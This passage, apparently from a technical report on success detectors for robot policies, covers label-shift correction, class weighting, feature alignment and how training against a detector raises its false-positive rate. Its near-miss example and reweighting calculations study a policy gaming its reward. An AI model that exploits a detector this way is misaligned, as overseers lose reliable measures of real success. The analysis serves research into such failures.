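Alexandari and colleagues also changed s_train from the share of labelled successes, used by Saerens and colleagues, to the average calibrated score on held-out source episodes. They prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns the original success rate only if s_train is this average. Suppose the scores average 0.55 on a set in which half the episodes succeeded. If the engineer enters 0.50 as s_train, EM's first round moves the estimate to 0.55 and later rounds push it further, although the success rate has not changed. Fitting b by maximum likelihood makes the average score equal the share of successes in the held-out set, so both choices then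 give the same s_train. It also handles detectors with complicated class weights, such as RoboJev, because the recalibrated scores match the held-out set's success rate on average, whatever weights the builder used.

### Maximum likelihood compared with BBSE

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with BBSE and its regularised version, RLLS, on image classifiers. In one test on CIFAR-10, they drew very uneven class shares at random and gave each method 8,000 labelled source images and 8,000 unlabelled target images. BBSE and RLLS used scores instead of verdicts in this test. The table shows the median squared error in the estimated class weights, multiplied by 1,000.

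| Calibration | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Without calibration, EM's error was more than eight times that of the other two methods. With bias correction, it was less than a quarter as large. Temperature scaling alone barely helped.

In a dataset of retina photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, healthy eyes made up 73% of the source data. When Alexandari and colleagues raised that share to 90% and used 500 images, EM with bias correction had an error of 0.023, compared with 0.038 for RLLS and 0.055 for BBSE. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RLLS had a lower error than EM when the shift was mild and the samples were large.

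Garg and colleagues explain the difference between BBSE and maximum likelihood. Under label shift, any summary of an episode keeps the same distribution within the successes and within the failures. An engineer can therefore choose a summary and find the success rate that best reproduces its distribution in the target. BBSE uses the verdict as the summary, and maximum likelihood uses the calibrated score. Replacing each score with the share of successes among episodes that got the same verdict is also a form of calibration, but a coarse one, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same number. BBSE is therefore roughly maximum likelihood with coarse calibration.

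"A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation" proves that maximum likelihood converges to the true class shares if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from scores, is invertible. More target episodes reduce the estimation error, except for the part caused by miscalibration. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the squared error of maximum likelihood was 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's. Maximum likelihood lost this advantage when it was run on the coarse scores from the confusion matrix, so the gain came from the finer scores and not from the fitting method.

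A yes/no detector probably gains less, and mostly when successes are rare. Suppose the running example's detector splits its acceptances into confident and doubtful ones. It confidently accepts 80% of successes and 0.5% of failures, and doubtfully accepts 15% of successes and 4.5% of failures. With 200 episodes and known rates, the standard error of the estimate is:

| Success rate s | Verdicts only | Three levels of score | Expert labels |
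|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0 points | 1.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.50 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points | 3.5 points |

Using the detector's scores removes most of the uncertainty that its errors add when the success rate is 2%, but makes almost no difference when it is 50%. The gain also depends on knowing that the detector confidently accepts only 0.5% of failures, and a sample of 100 labelled failures would contain only 0.5 such cases on average. With few labels, the single false positive rate that BBSE uses is easier to measure.

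### Retraining with weights

An engineer can also retrain the detector on its old labelled episodes with BBSE's class weights instead of correcting its scores. These weights often have little lasting effect in large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs no longer depended clearly on its class weights. Networks with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (78%), although the 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which reduces noise. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT,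 a language model, to recognise paraphrases. In a test that imitated label shift on CIFAR-10, weighting improved accuracy at first, but the benefit wore off.

The effect of weighting the training examples fades because a network that already classifies them all correctly can keep lowering the loss by making its scores more extreme. For an example classified correctly with log-odds m, the loss is about exp(−m). Multiplying that loss by a weight of 4 has the same effect as reducing m by log 4, or about 1.4, which matters when m is 2 but hardly at all when m is 20. Theory for linear networks shows that the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, so its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the theory to deep models.

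In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without re-weighting the loss, the network told the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps to separate the two rare ones. With re-weighting, it learned all the distinctions at similar speeds, and its progress on them was balanced by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends at the same solution with or without re-weighting.

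Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, restored part of the effect of weighting, while dropout did not. They object that the strength of the correction then depends on a regularisation setting that has nothing to do with the success rate. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the effect of adding class-dependent constants to the log-odds during training also fades unless the engineer regularises or stops early. Earlier studies reviewed in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) found that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, so weighting is more promising for a small classifier on top of a frozen vision model than for a vision-language model fine-tuned as a whole.

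Prior correction avoids the difficulty because it changes the scores after training, but it still needs those scores to be calibrated. If an overconfident detector scores an episode at 0.9999, correcting from a 50% to a 10% success rate only lowers the score to 0.9991. A change in the success rate alone doesn't justify retraining. Retraining is worthwhile when the builder has new labels, or when the detector is too small to fit all its training episodes, so that reducing some errors increases others.

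### Corrected probabilities as rewards

Corrected probabilities are better for filtering and progress reports. If an engineer keeps only episodes with a corrected probability above 0.80, at least 80% of them should be successes at any success rate, provided that label shift holds and the scores are calibrated. With a raw cut-off of 0.80 and a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, episodes at the cut-off would have only a 31% chance of success. When EM has converged, the average corrected probability also equals the estimated success rate, so the individual scores are consistent with the progress report.

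It is less clear that the corrected probability should be used as the reward. No published experiment appears to have compared corrected and uncorrected rewards during policy training, so the argument here is based on the formula. The table shows the rewards that a detector trained on balanced data would give to three kinds of episode. The last column is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the success rate.

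| Raw score | Reward at s = 0.10 | Reward at s = 0.50 | Reward at s = 0.90 | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 4.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −2.2 |

If the corrected probability is used as the reward, the same episode gets a higher reward as the policy improves. A doubtful episode with a raw score of 0.70 gets 0.21 when the policy's success rate is 10% and 0.95 when it is 90%. This shrinks the incentive to turn doubtful results into clear ones, because a clear success gets 0.71 more than the doubtful episode at 10% success but only 0.04 more at 90%. If the algorithm learns from a replay buffer and keeps the old rewards, it will favor recent episodes over equally good older ones. Recomputing the stored rewards after each new estimate of the success rate removes this bias toward recent episodes.

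Errors in the estimated success rate also cause errors in the reward. In the running example, with 200 episodes and a true success rate of 2%, the estimate could easily be 0.5% or 4%. An episode with a raw score of 0.70 would get a reward of 0.012 in the first case and 0.089 in the second, a more than sevenfold difference due only to sampling noise.

An overestimate can also feed itself. Suppose a policy succeeds clearly in 10% of episodes, with a score of 0.99, and fails clearly in the rest, with a score of 0.01. It then learns to turn some of the failures into near misses. The detector scores these at 0.70, although all of them are failures. The true success rate stays at 10%, but EM counts part of each near miss as a success:

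| Share of near misses | True success rate | EM's estimate | Corrected reward for a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9% | 0.19 |
| 30% | 10% | 22% | 0.39 |
| 60% | 10% | 54% | 0.74 |

As the policy produces more near misses, each one receives more reward. This example violates the label shift assumption because the failures have changed, but a policy can easily change in this way during training.

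The log likelihood ratio would give a near miss a reward of 0.8 in every row. The policy can still learn near misses, because they get a higher reward than clear failures. On a scale where a clear failure is 0 and a clear success is 1, a near miss initially gets 0.59 under the log likelihood ratio, compared with 0.21 under the corrected probability at EM's 9% estimate. The advantage of the log likelihood ratio is that the reward doesn't rise as near misses become more common. It is also less sensitive to calibration. In Platt scaling, the coefficient b adds the same constant to every episode's reward, which a baseline removes if each episode gets one reward. The coefficient a only changes the reward's scale, which has much the same effect as changing the KL penalty β.

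The log likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Raising a raw score from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the reward, although the chance of success barely changes, so a policy could gain a lot by making its successes look slightly more typical. Clipping the ratio limits this gain. Another option is to correct every score to the same fixed success rate throughout training. The reward then stays between 0 and 1, and the same record always earns the same amount. A low fixed rate also reduces the reward for doubtful episodes.

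If the reward in the KL-penalised objective is the logarithm of the probability of success and β is 1, the optimal policy's records have the same distribution as the records of the initial policy's successes. This holds only if the probability is calculated for the initial policy's success rate, even after the current policy has improved. An engineer can therefore estimate that rate once, before reinforcement learning starts, and use it for the reward, while updating a separate estimate of the current policy's rate for filtering and reports.

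## Why aligning feature distributions lowers accuracy when success rates differ

Prior correction fails if the laboratory moves a camera or changes the lighting, because label shift no longer holds, and a better estimate of the success rate won't help. Feature alignment, a popular remedy for changed appearance, needs no target labels and trains the detector's internal representation until source and target episodes have the same overall distribution. But a difference in success rate also makes the two distributions differ, and alignment removes that difference too.

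### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known form of feature alignment is domain-adversarial training, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes in detail. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the record of an episode into a list of numbers, its features. A success classifier predicts the outcome from the features. A discriminator guesses from the same features whether the episode came from the source or the target. Each training step works as follows:

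1. Pass a batch of labelled source episodes and a batch of unlabelled target episodes through the extractor.
2. Compute the success classifier's loss on the source episodes.
3. Compute the discriminator's loss on both batches.
4. Update the classifier and the discriminator to reduce their own losses.
5. Update the extractor to reduce the classifier's loss and increase the discriminator's loss.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator flips the sign of the gradient, so one backward pass does both steps 4 and 5. A trade-off parameter sets how much the extractor's update depends on the discriminator. If training works perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than guess.

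Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, trace the method to an upper bound by Ben-David and colleagues:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × (distance between source and target) + λ*

Here λ* is the lowest error, summed over both sets, that a single classifier can achieve. An engineer can measure the first two terms without target labels, and domain-adversarial training reduces both. Developers usually assume that λ* is small.

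Feature alignment looks like a good fit for success detectors, which usually have few labelled episodes and many unlabelled ones. It should reduce losses like RoboJev's lower balanced accuracy on unfamiliar robots and laboratories, because a detector that ignores the background and camera angle should work better in new settings.

Under pure label shift, however, the background and the camera angle are the same in both sets. Let p be the calibrated probability of success that a source-trained detector gives to record x. Then the target-to-source ratio is

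P_target(x) / P_source(x) = p × s_T/s_S + (1 − p) × (1 − s_T)/(1 − s_S)

where s_S and s_T are the source and target success rates. With s_S = 0.50 and s_T = 0.90, an episode with p = 0.95 is 1.72 times as common in the target as in the source, and one with p = 0.05 is only 0.28 times as common. The ratio depends on the record only through p. The best possible discriminator is therefore a success detector, and the extractor learns to hide the evidence of success from it.

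### A short proof of the harm

The harm follows from counting. The apparent success rate q differs from the true rate s only because of the detector's mistakes. False positives raise it and missed successes lower it:

q − s = (1 − s) × FPR − s × (1 − TPR)

The error rate ε, which is the share of all episodes that the detector misjudges, is the sum of the same two quantities:

ε = (1 − s) × FPR + s × (1 − TPR)

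So ε is at least |q − s|. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both sets, any verdict computed from them also has the same distribution, and q is equal in the source and the target. Then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |q − s_S| + |q − s_T| ≥ |s_T − s_S|

With a source success rate of 50% and a target success rate of 90%, a detector with exactly aligned feature distributions has source and target error rates that sum to at least 0.40. Without alignment, the running example's detector (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) has an error rate of 0.05 on each, a sum of 0.10.

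Training on source labels pushes the source error down, so most of the 0.40 combined error falls on the target. Suppose the aligned detector makes no source errors. It then accepts half of the source episodes and, because the features are aligned, half of the target episodes. Of 1,000 target episodes, 900 succeeded and it accepts only 500, so it rejects at least 400 successes. Its target accuracy is at most 60%, while a detector that accepted every episode would reach 90%.

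The result is even worse for a policy that succeeds 2% of the time. An aligned detector that makes no errors on source episodes accepts 500 of 1,000 target episodes. At most 20 of those are successes, so its precision is at most 0.04. The unaligned detector in the running example has a precision of 0.28 at the same success rate.

Alignment is never perfect in practice, but the proof also covers imperfect alignment. If the share of episodes falling in any region of feature space differs by at most d between the two sets, then q differs by at most d, and the errors sum to at least |s_T − s_S| − d. When the success rates are 50% and 90%, the errors can sum to 0.10 only if d is at least 0.30, so a good detector's features must be distributed differently in the two sets.

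Alignment also prevents BBSE from estimating the success rate correctly. BBSE infers a change in success rate from a change in q, and perfect alignment makes q the same in both sets, so the engineer would estimate that the policy has not improved.

### The theorem of Zhao and colleagues

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general bound of this kind. It uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, d_JS, is a metric, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

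The theorem applies to yes/no outcomes that the record fully determines, and to a classifier that uses one set of features for both domains. A corollary allows a separate extractor for each domain. Let Y be the true outcomes and Z the features. If d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≥ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T), then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ × (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

The proof goes from the source outcomes to the source verdicts, then to the target verdicts, then to the target outcomes:

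1. The distance between source and target outcomes is at most the sum of these three steps.
2. The middle step is at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T), because computing a verdict from features can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.
3. Each outer step is at most the square root of the error rate in that set. This uses the fact that |q − s| ≤ ε.
4. So √ε_S + √ε_T is at least d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T). Since √a + √b is at most √(2(a + b)), squaring gives the theorem.

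For success rates of 50% and 90%, the JS divergence between the outcome distributions is 0.147 (using base-2 logarithms, so the maximum is 1). If the features are perfectly aligned, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.073 on the summed error, less than a fifth of the 0.40 from the counting argument. The table compares the two bounds in this case.

| Source success rate | Target success rate | Counting bound | Theorem's bound |
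|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.128 |
| 0.292 | 0.542 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

The last row compares the PutCarrot policy before and after its three rounds of reinforcement learning. For yes/no outcomes and perfect alignment, the theorem's bound is never more than half the counting bound, because the JS divergence is at most the gap between the success rates and the final step of the proof halves the divergence. If the source error is zero, the fourth step gives a stronger bound on the target error. In the first row this is 0.147, still well below the counting bound of 0.40. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest.

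An engineer who has only unlabelled target episodes can't directly check the theorem's condition. Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge this practical difficulty and assume that the gap between theory and algorithm does no harm in the cases they study.

Zhao and colleagues tested domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images: MNIST, USPS (scanned post) and SVHN (house numbers). In four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, and then gradually fell while source accuracy kept rising. They then made the classes uneven. In one experiment, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target. In another, which is the closest to a success detector, they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the source's zeros. The decline in target accuracy, averaged over five runs, was stronger in both experiments.

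The experiments with uneven class shares are better evidence than the original pairs of digit sets. The three sets also differ in style, and the bound for their natural class shares is small, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell on the original pairs.

### Failure at equal success rates

The counting bound and the theorem's bound are both zero when the success rates are equal, but alignment can still fail completely, as an example from Zhao and colleagues shows. Source records are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are successes. Target records are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are successes. A classifier that accepts everything between −½ and 1½ is always right. Adding 1 to every source record and subtracting 1 from every target record aligns the two sets perfectly, since both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the successes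 are now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier that is right about a point in one set is wrong about it in the other, so its error rates on the two sets always sum to 1.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, proved a bound that covers this case. Let f_S(z) be the share of successes among source episodes with features z, and f_T(z) the same share in the target. Then

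ε_T ≥ M − ε_S − D

M is the average difference between f_S and f_T, taken over the source or the target features, whichever gives the larger value. D is the remaining difference between the two feature distributions. In the shifted-numbers example, M is 1, so a detector with no source errors must be wrong about every target episode.

The bound also recovers the counting result. If the features match perfectly, the averages of f_S and f_T are the two success rates, so M is at least 0.40 in the 50%-to-90% case. However, M depends on the target outcomes, which the engineer doesn't have, so the bound is useful for explaining a failure afterward but not for predicting one.

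A similar failure could happen to a robot. Suppose the source and target policies both succeed half the time. In the source, the arm always finishes on the left after a success and on the right after a failure, and in the target these positions are reversed. The features "the arm is on the left" and "the carrot is on the plate" each have the same distribution in both sets and predict every source outcome correctly, so both satisfy the training objective perfectly. The objective therefore doesn't favor the carrot feature, which is right about every target episode, over the arm feature, which is wrong about all of them. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) present an abstract version of this example in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Mehra and colleagues built similar cases from Gaussian clusters, including one where two solutions have equal training loss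 but only one works on the target.

### Coverage instead of equality

Johansson and colleagues argue that matching the two distributions is a stricter requirement than necessary. A detector can work on the target if the source contains enough examples of everything that occurs there, even in very different proportions, a condition they call sufficient support. Under label shift, a source set with both successes and failures meets this condition at any target success rate, provided that no common kind of target episode is too rare in the source. A detector trained on the source episodes without alignment should then work on the target.

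Lack of coverage can be measured with a divergence that counts only the places where the target density exceeds the source density and the source density is below a threshold. Consider two pairs of source and target distributions, where the source fully covers the target in the first pair but not in the second. The second pair is more similar by maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure used for alignment, but its coverage divergence is 0.33, compared with 0 for the first pair.

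Johansson and colleagues bound the target error by the sum of three terms: the source error reweighted to the target's mix of features, a penalty for regions the source data doesn't cover, and the error due to information the features discard. The last term is zero if the representation is invertible, meaning that the original record could be recovered from the features. Alignment encourages the extractor to discard information, and measuring the resulting term requires target labels. They suggest training the features to reconstruct the record, which makes the representation closer to invertible. The bound assumes covariate shift, so it applies to label shift only when the record determines the outcome.

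One experiment used MNIST as both source and target and removed digit classes from the target one after another. Training on source labels alone should do well in this setup, since the source contains every type of image in the target. Domain-adversarial training got steadily worse as more classes were removed. With MNIST-M, which overlays digits on photographs, as the target, alignment helped when the class shares were nearly equal, but its advantage over source-only training eventually disappeared.

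They then froze the aligned features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. It was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features had therefore kept the information about the digits, and accuracy had fallen because alignment matched target digits with the wrong source digits. This is some evidence against their concern about lost information, at least for images this simple.

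Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, note that standard alignment can increase λ*, the third term of Ben-David's bound, without limit. Their training method lets the target density in feature space be up to 1 + β times the source density, for a chosen β, and penalises only the excess. The rule is asymmetric because it allows the source to contain episodes that the target lacks, but not the reverse.

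For a detector, a perfect set of features satisfies the rule only if

1 + β ≥ the larger of s_T/s_S and (1 − s_T)/(1 − s_S)

If the success rate is 50% in the source set and 90% in the target set, the factor must be at least 1.8. With a factor of 1.2, a detector with no source errors can accept at most 60% of target episodes, so it misjudges at least 30% of them. A factor of 2 is enough for any target success rate if the source set is balanced. If the source policy succeeds 2% of the time, a target success rate of 50% requires a factor of 25.

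With a balanced source and a factor of 2, the relaxed rule would also allow every target episode, including the failures, to have the features of source successes. Relaxed alignment stops the penalty from forcing errors, but it doesn't ensure that target successes match source successes. Wu and colleagues report benefits on synthetic and real datasets and state the assumptions under which the method is sound.

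### Weighted and class-conditional alignment

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) keeps strict alignment but changes the distribution the target has to match. It assumes generalised label shift, meaning that successes have the same feature distribution in source and target, and so do failures. The raw images may still look completely different, as simulated and real footage do.

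Under this assumption, TPR and FPR are the same in both sets, so the sum of the two errors is at most twice the larger of the miss rate and the FPR. In the running example, this limit is 0.10 for any pair of success rates.

The engineer can't match successes with successes directly, because the target has no labels. But under generalised label shift, the target's features have the same distribution as the source's features once the source's successes and failures are reweighted to the target's success rate. When the success rate goes from 50% to 90%, the weights are 1.8 for successes and 0.2 for failures. The weighted source then has 90% successes, so matching it to the target no longer forces errors. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted matching is also sufficient for generalised label shift if the features of successes and failures fall in separate regions, and those regions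 are the same in the source and target.

Their algorithm, IWDAN, makes three changes to domain-adversarial training. It re-estimates the class weights after every pass through the data with BBSE's confusion-matrix calculation, but doesn't allow negative weights. It multiplies each source episode's discriminator loss by the weight for that episode's outcome, and it balances the classes in the classifier's loss.

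They tested it on pairs of digit sets and on VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. They then repeated both tests with uneven classes, keeping only 30% of the source examples from the first half of the classes. The table shows target accuracy in percent.

| | Digits | Digits, uneven | VisDA | VisDA, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
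| Plain alignment | 93.2 | 83.2 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| IWDAN | 94.9 | 92.5 | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| IWDAN with true weights | 95.3 | 94.5 | 64.2 | 62.1 |

Plain alignment still beat no adaptation in the uneven cases, but its advantage on VisDA shrank from 13.5 points to 3.8. Alignment helped because the images in each pair look different, but the mismatch in class shares took away part of the gain. These figures also overstate how well plain alignment would do in practice, because they are the best target accuracy at any point in training. Its accuracy falls after a few passes, and someone without target labels wouldn't know when to stop.

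Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that accuracy falls because the feature extractor maps examples from classes that are more common in the target data than in the source data onto source classes that are less common in the target. In a success detector for an improving policy, this would give some real successes the features of failures.

On 100 further digit tasks with varying class shares, IWDAN beat plain alignment every time, by 6.55% on average, and the gain grew with the mismatch. In an ablation on the uneven digits, balancing the classifier's loss alone raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, weighting the discriminator's loss alone raised it to 94.4%, and doing both raised it to 94.5%. The small effect of the classifier weights fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that class weights matter little in large networks.

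An error in the estimated weights can persist through training. If training has aligned the target features with source data weighted to the wrong success rate, and the source error is zero, the confusion-matrix calculation returns the same wrong rate. The algorithm starts from equal weights, which assume no shift, and could in principle stay there. In the experiments, the weights moved towards the true values but didn't reach them. An engineer can reduce this risk by estimating the success rate with a separate detector trained without alignment, if the change in appearance is small enough that the detector's error rates stay about the same on the target data.

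The counting argument also gives a lower bound on the total error when the weights are wrong. If the engineer weights the source to a success rate of 0.25 and the true target rate is 0.20, the errors on the weighted source and the target sum to at least 0.05. This minimum is much lower than the 0.30 that results from alignment without weighting when the source is balanced.

After moving a camera, the engineer can sometimes avoid weights by running the old policy checkpoint again from the same kinds of starting scene. Those episodes have the same success rate as the labelled ones, apart from sampling noise, so alignment only has to remove the effect of the camera change. The shifted-numbers failure can still occur.

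The conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN) instead gives the discriminator the product of the features and the classifier's predicted probabilities. This encourages the network to align predicted successes in one domain with predicted successes in the other. CDAN did better than plain alignment on the uneven sets, with 88.2% on digits and 60.2% on VisDA, and adding class weights raised these to 93.2% and 65.8%. But the lower bound on the summed error also applies to CDAN. The method also depends on its own predictions, which Mehra and colleagues found reinforce correct matches when they are good and incorrect matches when they are bad.

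### Broader benchmarks

The experiments above mostly compare a new method with the one it modifies. *RLSbench* compared many methods, with results less favourable to adaptation. Popular adaptation methods often beat a source-only classifier when the class shares didn't change, but did worse than it when the shares changed severely. The weighted version of CDAN, which had done well in Tachet des Combes and colleagues' tests, often failed to beat the source-only classifier.

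In *RLSbench*, two simple corrections did better than the specialised methods. The first resamples the data to balance the classes, using labels for the source and the classifier's predictions for the target. The second, applied after training, reweights the final classifier to match the estimated target class shares, which for a yes/no detector is prior correction. With both corrections, existing methods, including CDAN-style alignment, clearly beat source-only training.

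Resampling by the detector's predictions brings the two success rates closer together before alignment, but it helps least when the detector is inaccurate and most needs to improve. When 90% of target episodes are successes, the detector in the running example accepts 86% of all target episodes, and 99% of those are successes. Among the episodes it rejects, 32% are successes. Sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected episodes gives a set with 66% successes, so the gap to a balanced source falls from 40 percentage points to 16. The weaker detector (TPR 0.77, FPR 0.23) rejects so many successes that the resampled set still has 85%, and the gap falls only to 35 points.

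Two more recent papers identify the same cause. *Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) generated graphs with two kinds of node, in a 1:3 ratio in the target. It attributes the failure of an existing adversarial method to matching only the overall distributions, and reduces the mismatch between classes by linking similar nodes across the two graphs. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that methods of this kind assume equal class shares and can perform worse than no adaptation. It also warns that training on predicted labels can accumulate errors if the probabilities are miscalibrated.

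*Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) studied a harder setting, in which the source images are unavailable. Half of its extended baselines did no better than the unadapted model. Aligning features contributed 4.70 of the 5.51 points gained when adapting from photographs to clip art, but only 1.08 of 7.63 points in the other direction. The source model transferred worse to clip art, which suggests that alignment helps most when appearance has changed a lot, although two directions are too few to be sure.

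### Alignment in reward learning

Few researchers have applied feature alignment to success detectors. *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (2021) tested domain adaptation techniques on image classifiers that judge whether a robot completed its task, and said that no one had applied such techniques to reward learning before.

*Learning on the Job* (2022) trained a reward classifier for inserting industrial connectors on 25 kinds of connector and tested it on five others. Plain domain-adversarial training was no more accurate than ordinary training, because the network could satisfy the discriminator with degenerate features. Adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the features can carry, made the classifier focus on the connector and socket instead of irrelevant parts of the image. The paper aimed to transfer the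 reward to new connectors, not to later checkpoints of one policy. The counting argument still applies if some connectors have a higher share of successful insertions than others, so the training data should have similar success rates across connectors.

Success rates differ most in imitation learning, where demonstrations are normally all successes and a new agent's attempts are nearly all failures. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) trains a simulated agent on demonstrations filmed from a different camera angle. The agent's results were competitive with learning from its own viewpoint, whereas directly transferring a policy trained from the other viewpoint failed badly. But a discriminator that separates demonstrations from attempts by camera angle can separate them just as well by outcome. If an engineer aligned only these two sets, a success detector's error rates on them would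 sum to nearly 1.

*Domain-Adversarial and Conditional State Space Model for Imitation Learning* (2020) addresses this problem by adding "novice" data, which are unsuccessful attempts recorded in the same setting as the expert's demonstrations. The domain discriminator separates the agent's attempts from the combined expert and novice data, so an episode's outcome is a less reliable clue to its source. A separate discriminator learns to recognise good behaviour and provides the reward.

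The loss gives expert and novice data equal weight, so if all the novice attempts fail, the agent's data is aligned with a set that has 50% successes throughout training. For an agent that never succeeds, the mismatch in success rates is 50 percentage points, compared with 100 if the loss used only expert data. The mismatch disappears when the agent's success rate reaches 50%, then grows to 40 points at 90%. Weighting the expert data by the agent's estimated success rate, and the novice data by the remainder, would keep the success rates matched as the agent improves.

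## How training against a detector changes its error rates

BBSE, prior correction and weighted alignment all assume that, as the policy improves, successes keep looking the same to the detector as earlier successes, and failures the same as earlier failures. This is most plausible when the detector is used only for evaluation and the reward comes from another source. When the detector's output is the reward, training makes the kinds of episodes it accepts more common, including failures that it accepts by mistake. The FPR then rises even if the detector, the cameras and the task stay the same.

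### Reweighting by the detector's verdict

When the reward is the true outcome, the reweighting formula for KL-penalised training gives exact label shift. Suppose instead that the reward is the detector's verdict, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, and that the detector always gives the same verdict on the same episode. The best policy then makes every accepted episode k = exp(1/β) times as common relative to the rejected ones. The results in the rest of this subsection are calculated from this formula, not measured.

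Among the successes, accepted episodes grow by a factor of k relative to rejected ones. The same happens among the failures, so training multiplies the odds of both error-rate figures by k:

TPR_new / (1 − TPR_new) = k × TPR / (1 − TPR)

FPR_new / (1 − FPR_new) = k × FPR / (1 − FPR)

Precision stays constant, because accepted successes and accepted failures grow by the same factor.

In 1,000 episodes from a policy with 20% success, the running example's detector (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) accepts 190 successes and 40 failures, and rejects 10 successes and 760 failures. With k = 10, the accepted successes grow to 1,900 and the accepted failures to 400, which brings the total to 3,070. The success rate is now 1,910/3,070, or 0.62, and the FPR is 400/1,160, or 0.34. Precision is still 1,900/2,300, or 0.83. Under pure label shift, a rise to 62% success would have raised precision to 0.97.

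| k | Success rate s | FPR | Apparent rate q | Precision | Precision under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The success rate can't exceed the detector's precision on the initial policy, here 0.83, however large k becomes. A policy that imitates only the accepted episodes has the same limit.

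The cap exists only because the detector's verdicts are repeatable. If its errors were drawn at random on each evaluation, the odds of success would be multiplied by exp(J/β), which is 7.9 here, and the success rate would reach 0.67 with the FPR still at 0.05.

Reweighting also changes the mix of failures. In the earlier example, near misses made up a tenth of all failures, and the detector accepted 41% of them and 1% of the obvious failures. With k = 10, near misses make up about a third of failures. This change in mix alone would raise the FPR only to 0.14. The rest of the rise to 0.34 comes from higher acceptance rates within each kind of failure. The detector now accepts 87% of near misses, because reweighting favors the ones it accepts. Splitting the failures into kinds and assuming label shift for each kind would therefore correct less than half of the rise.

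Like exact label shift, the calculation requires a policy at the exact optimum, deterministic outcomes, and a network that can change each episode's probability independently. Both hold only within a single scene or prompt. If half of the scenes have an 80% success rate and half have 20%, the detector's pooled precision falls from 0.95 to 0.92 at k = 10, because the hard scenes supply a larger share of the accepted episodes than before. Reweighting alone can therefore cause a small decline in precision.

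### A robot policy that improved and then declined

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small robot policy that takes images and instructions, on simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Spatial benchmark. The only reward was the verdict of a detector, a vision-language model, on each episode. They logged the detector's error rates throughout training and used the true outcomes from the simulator only for logging.

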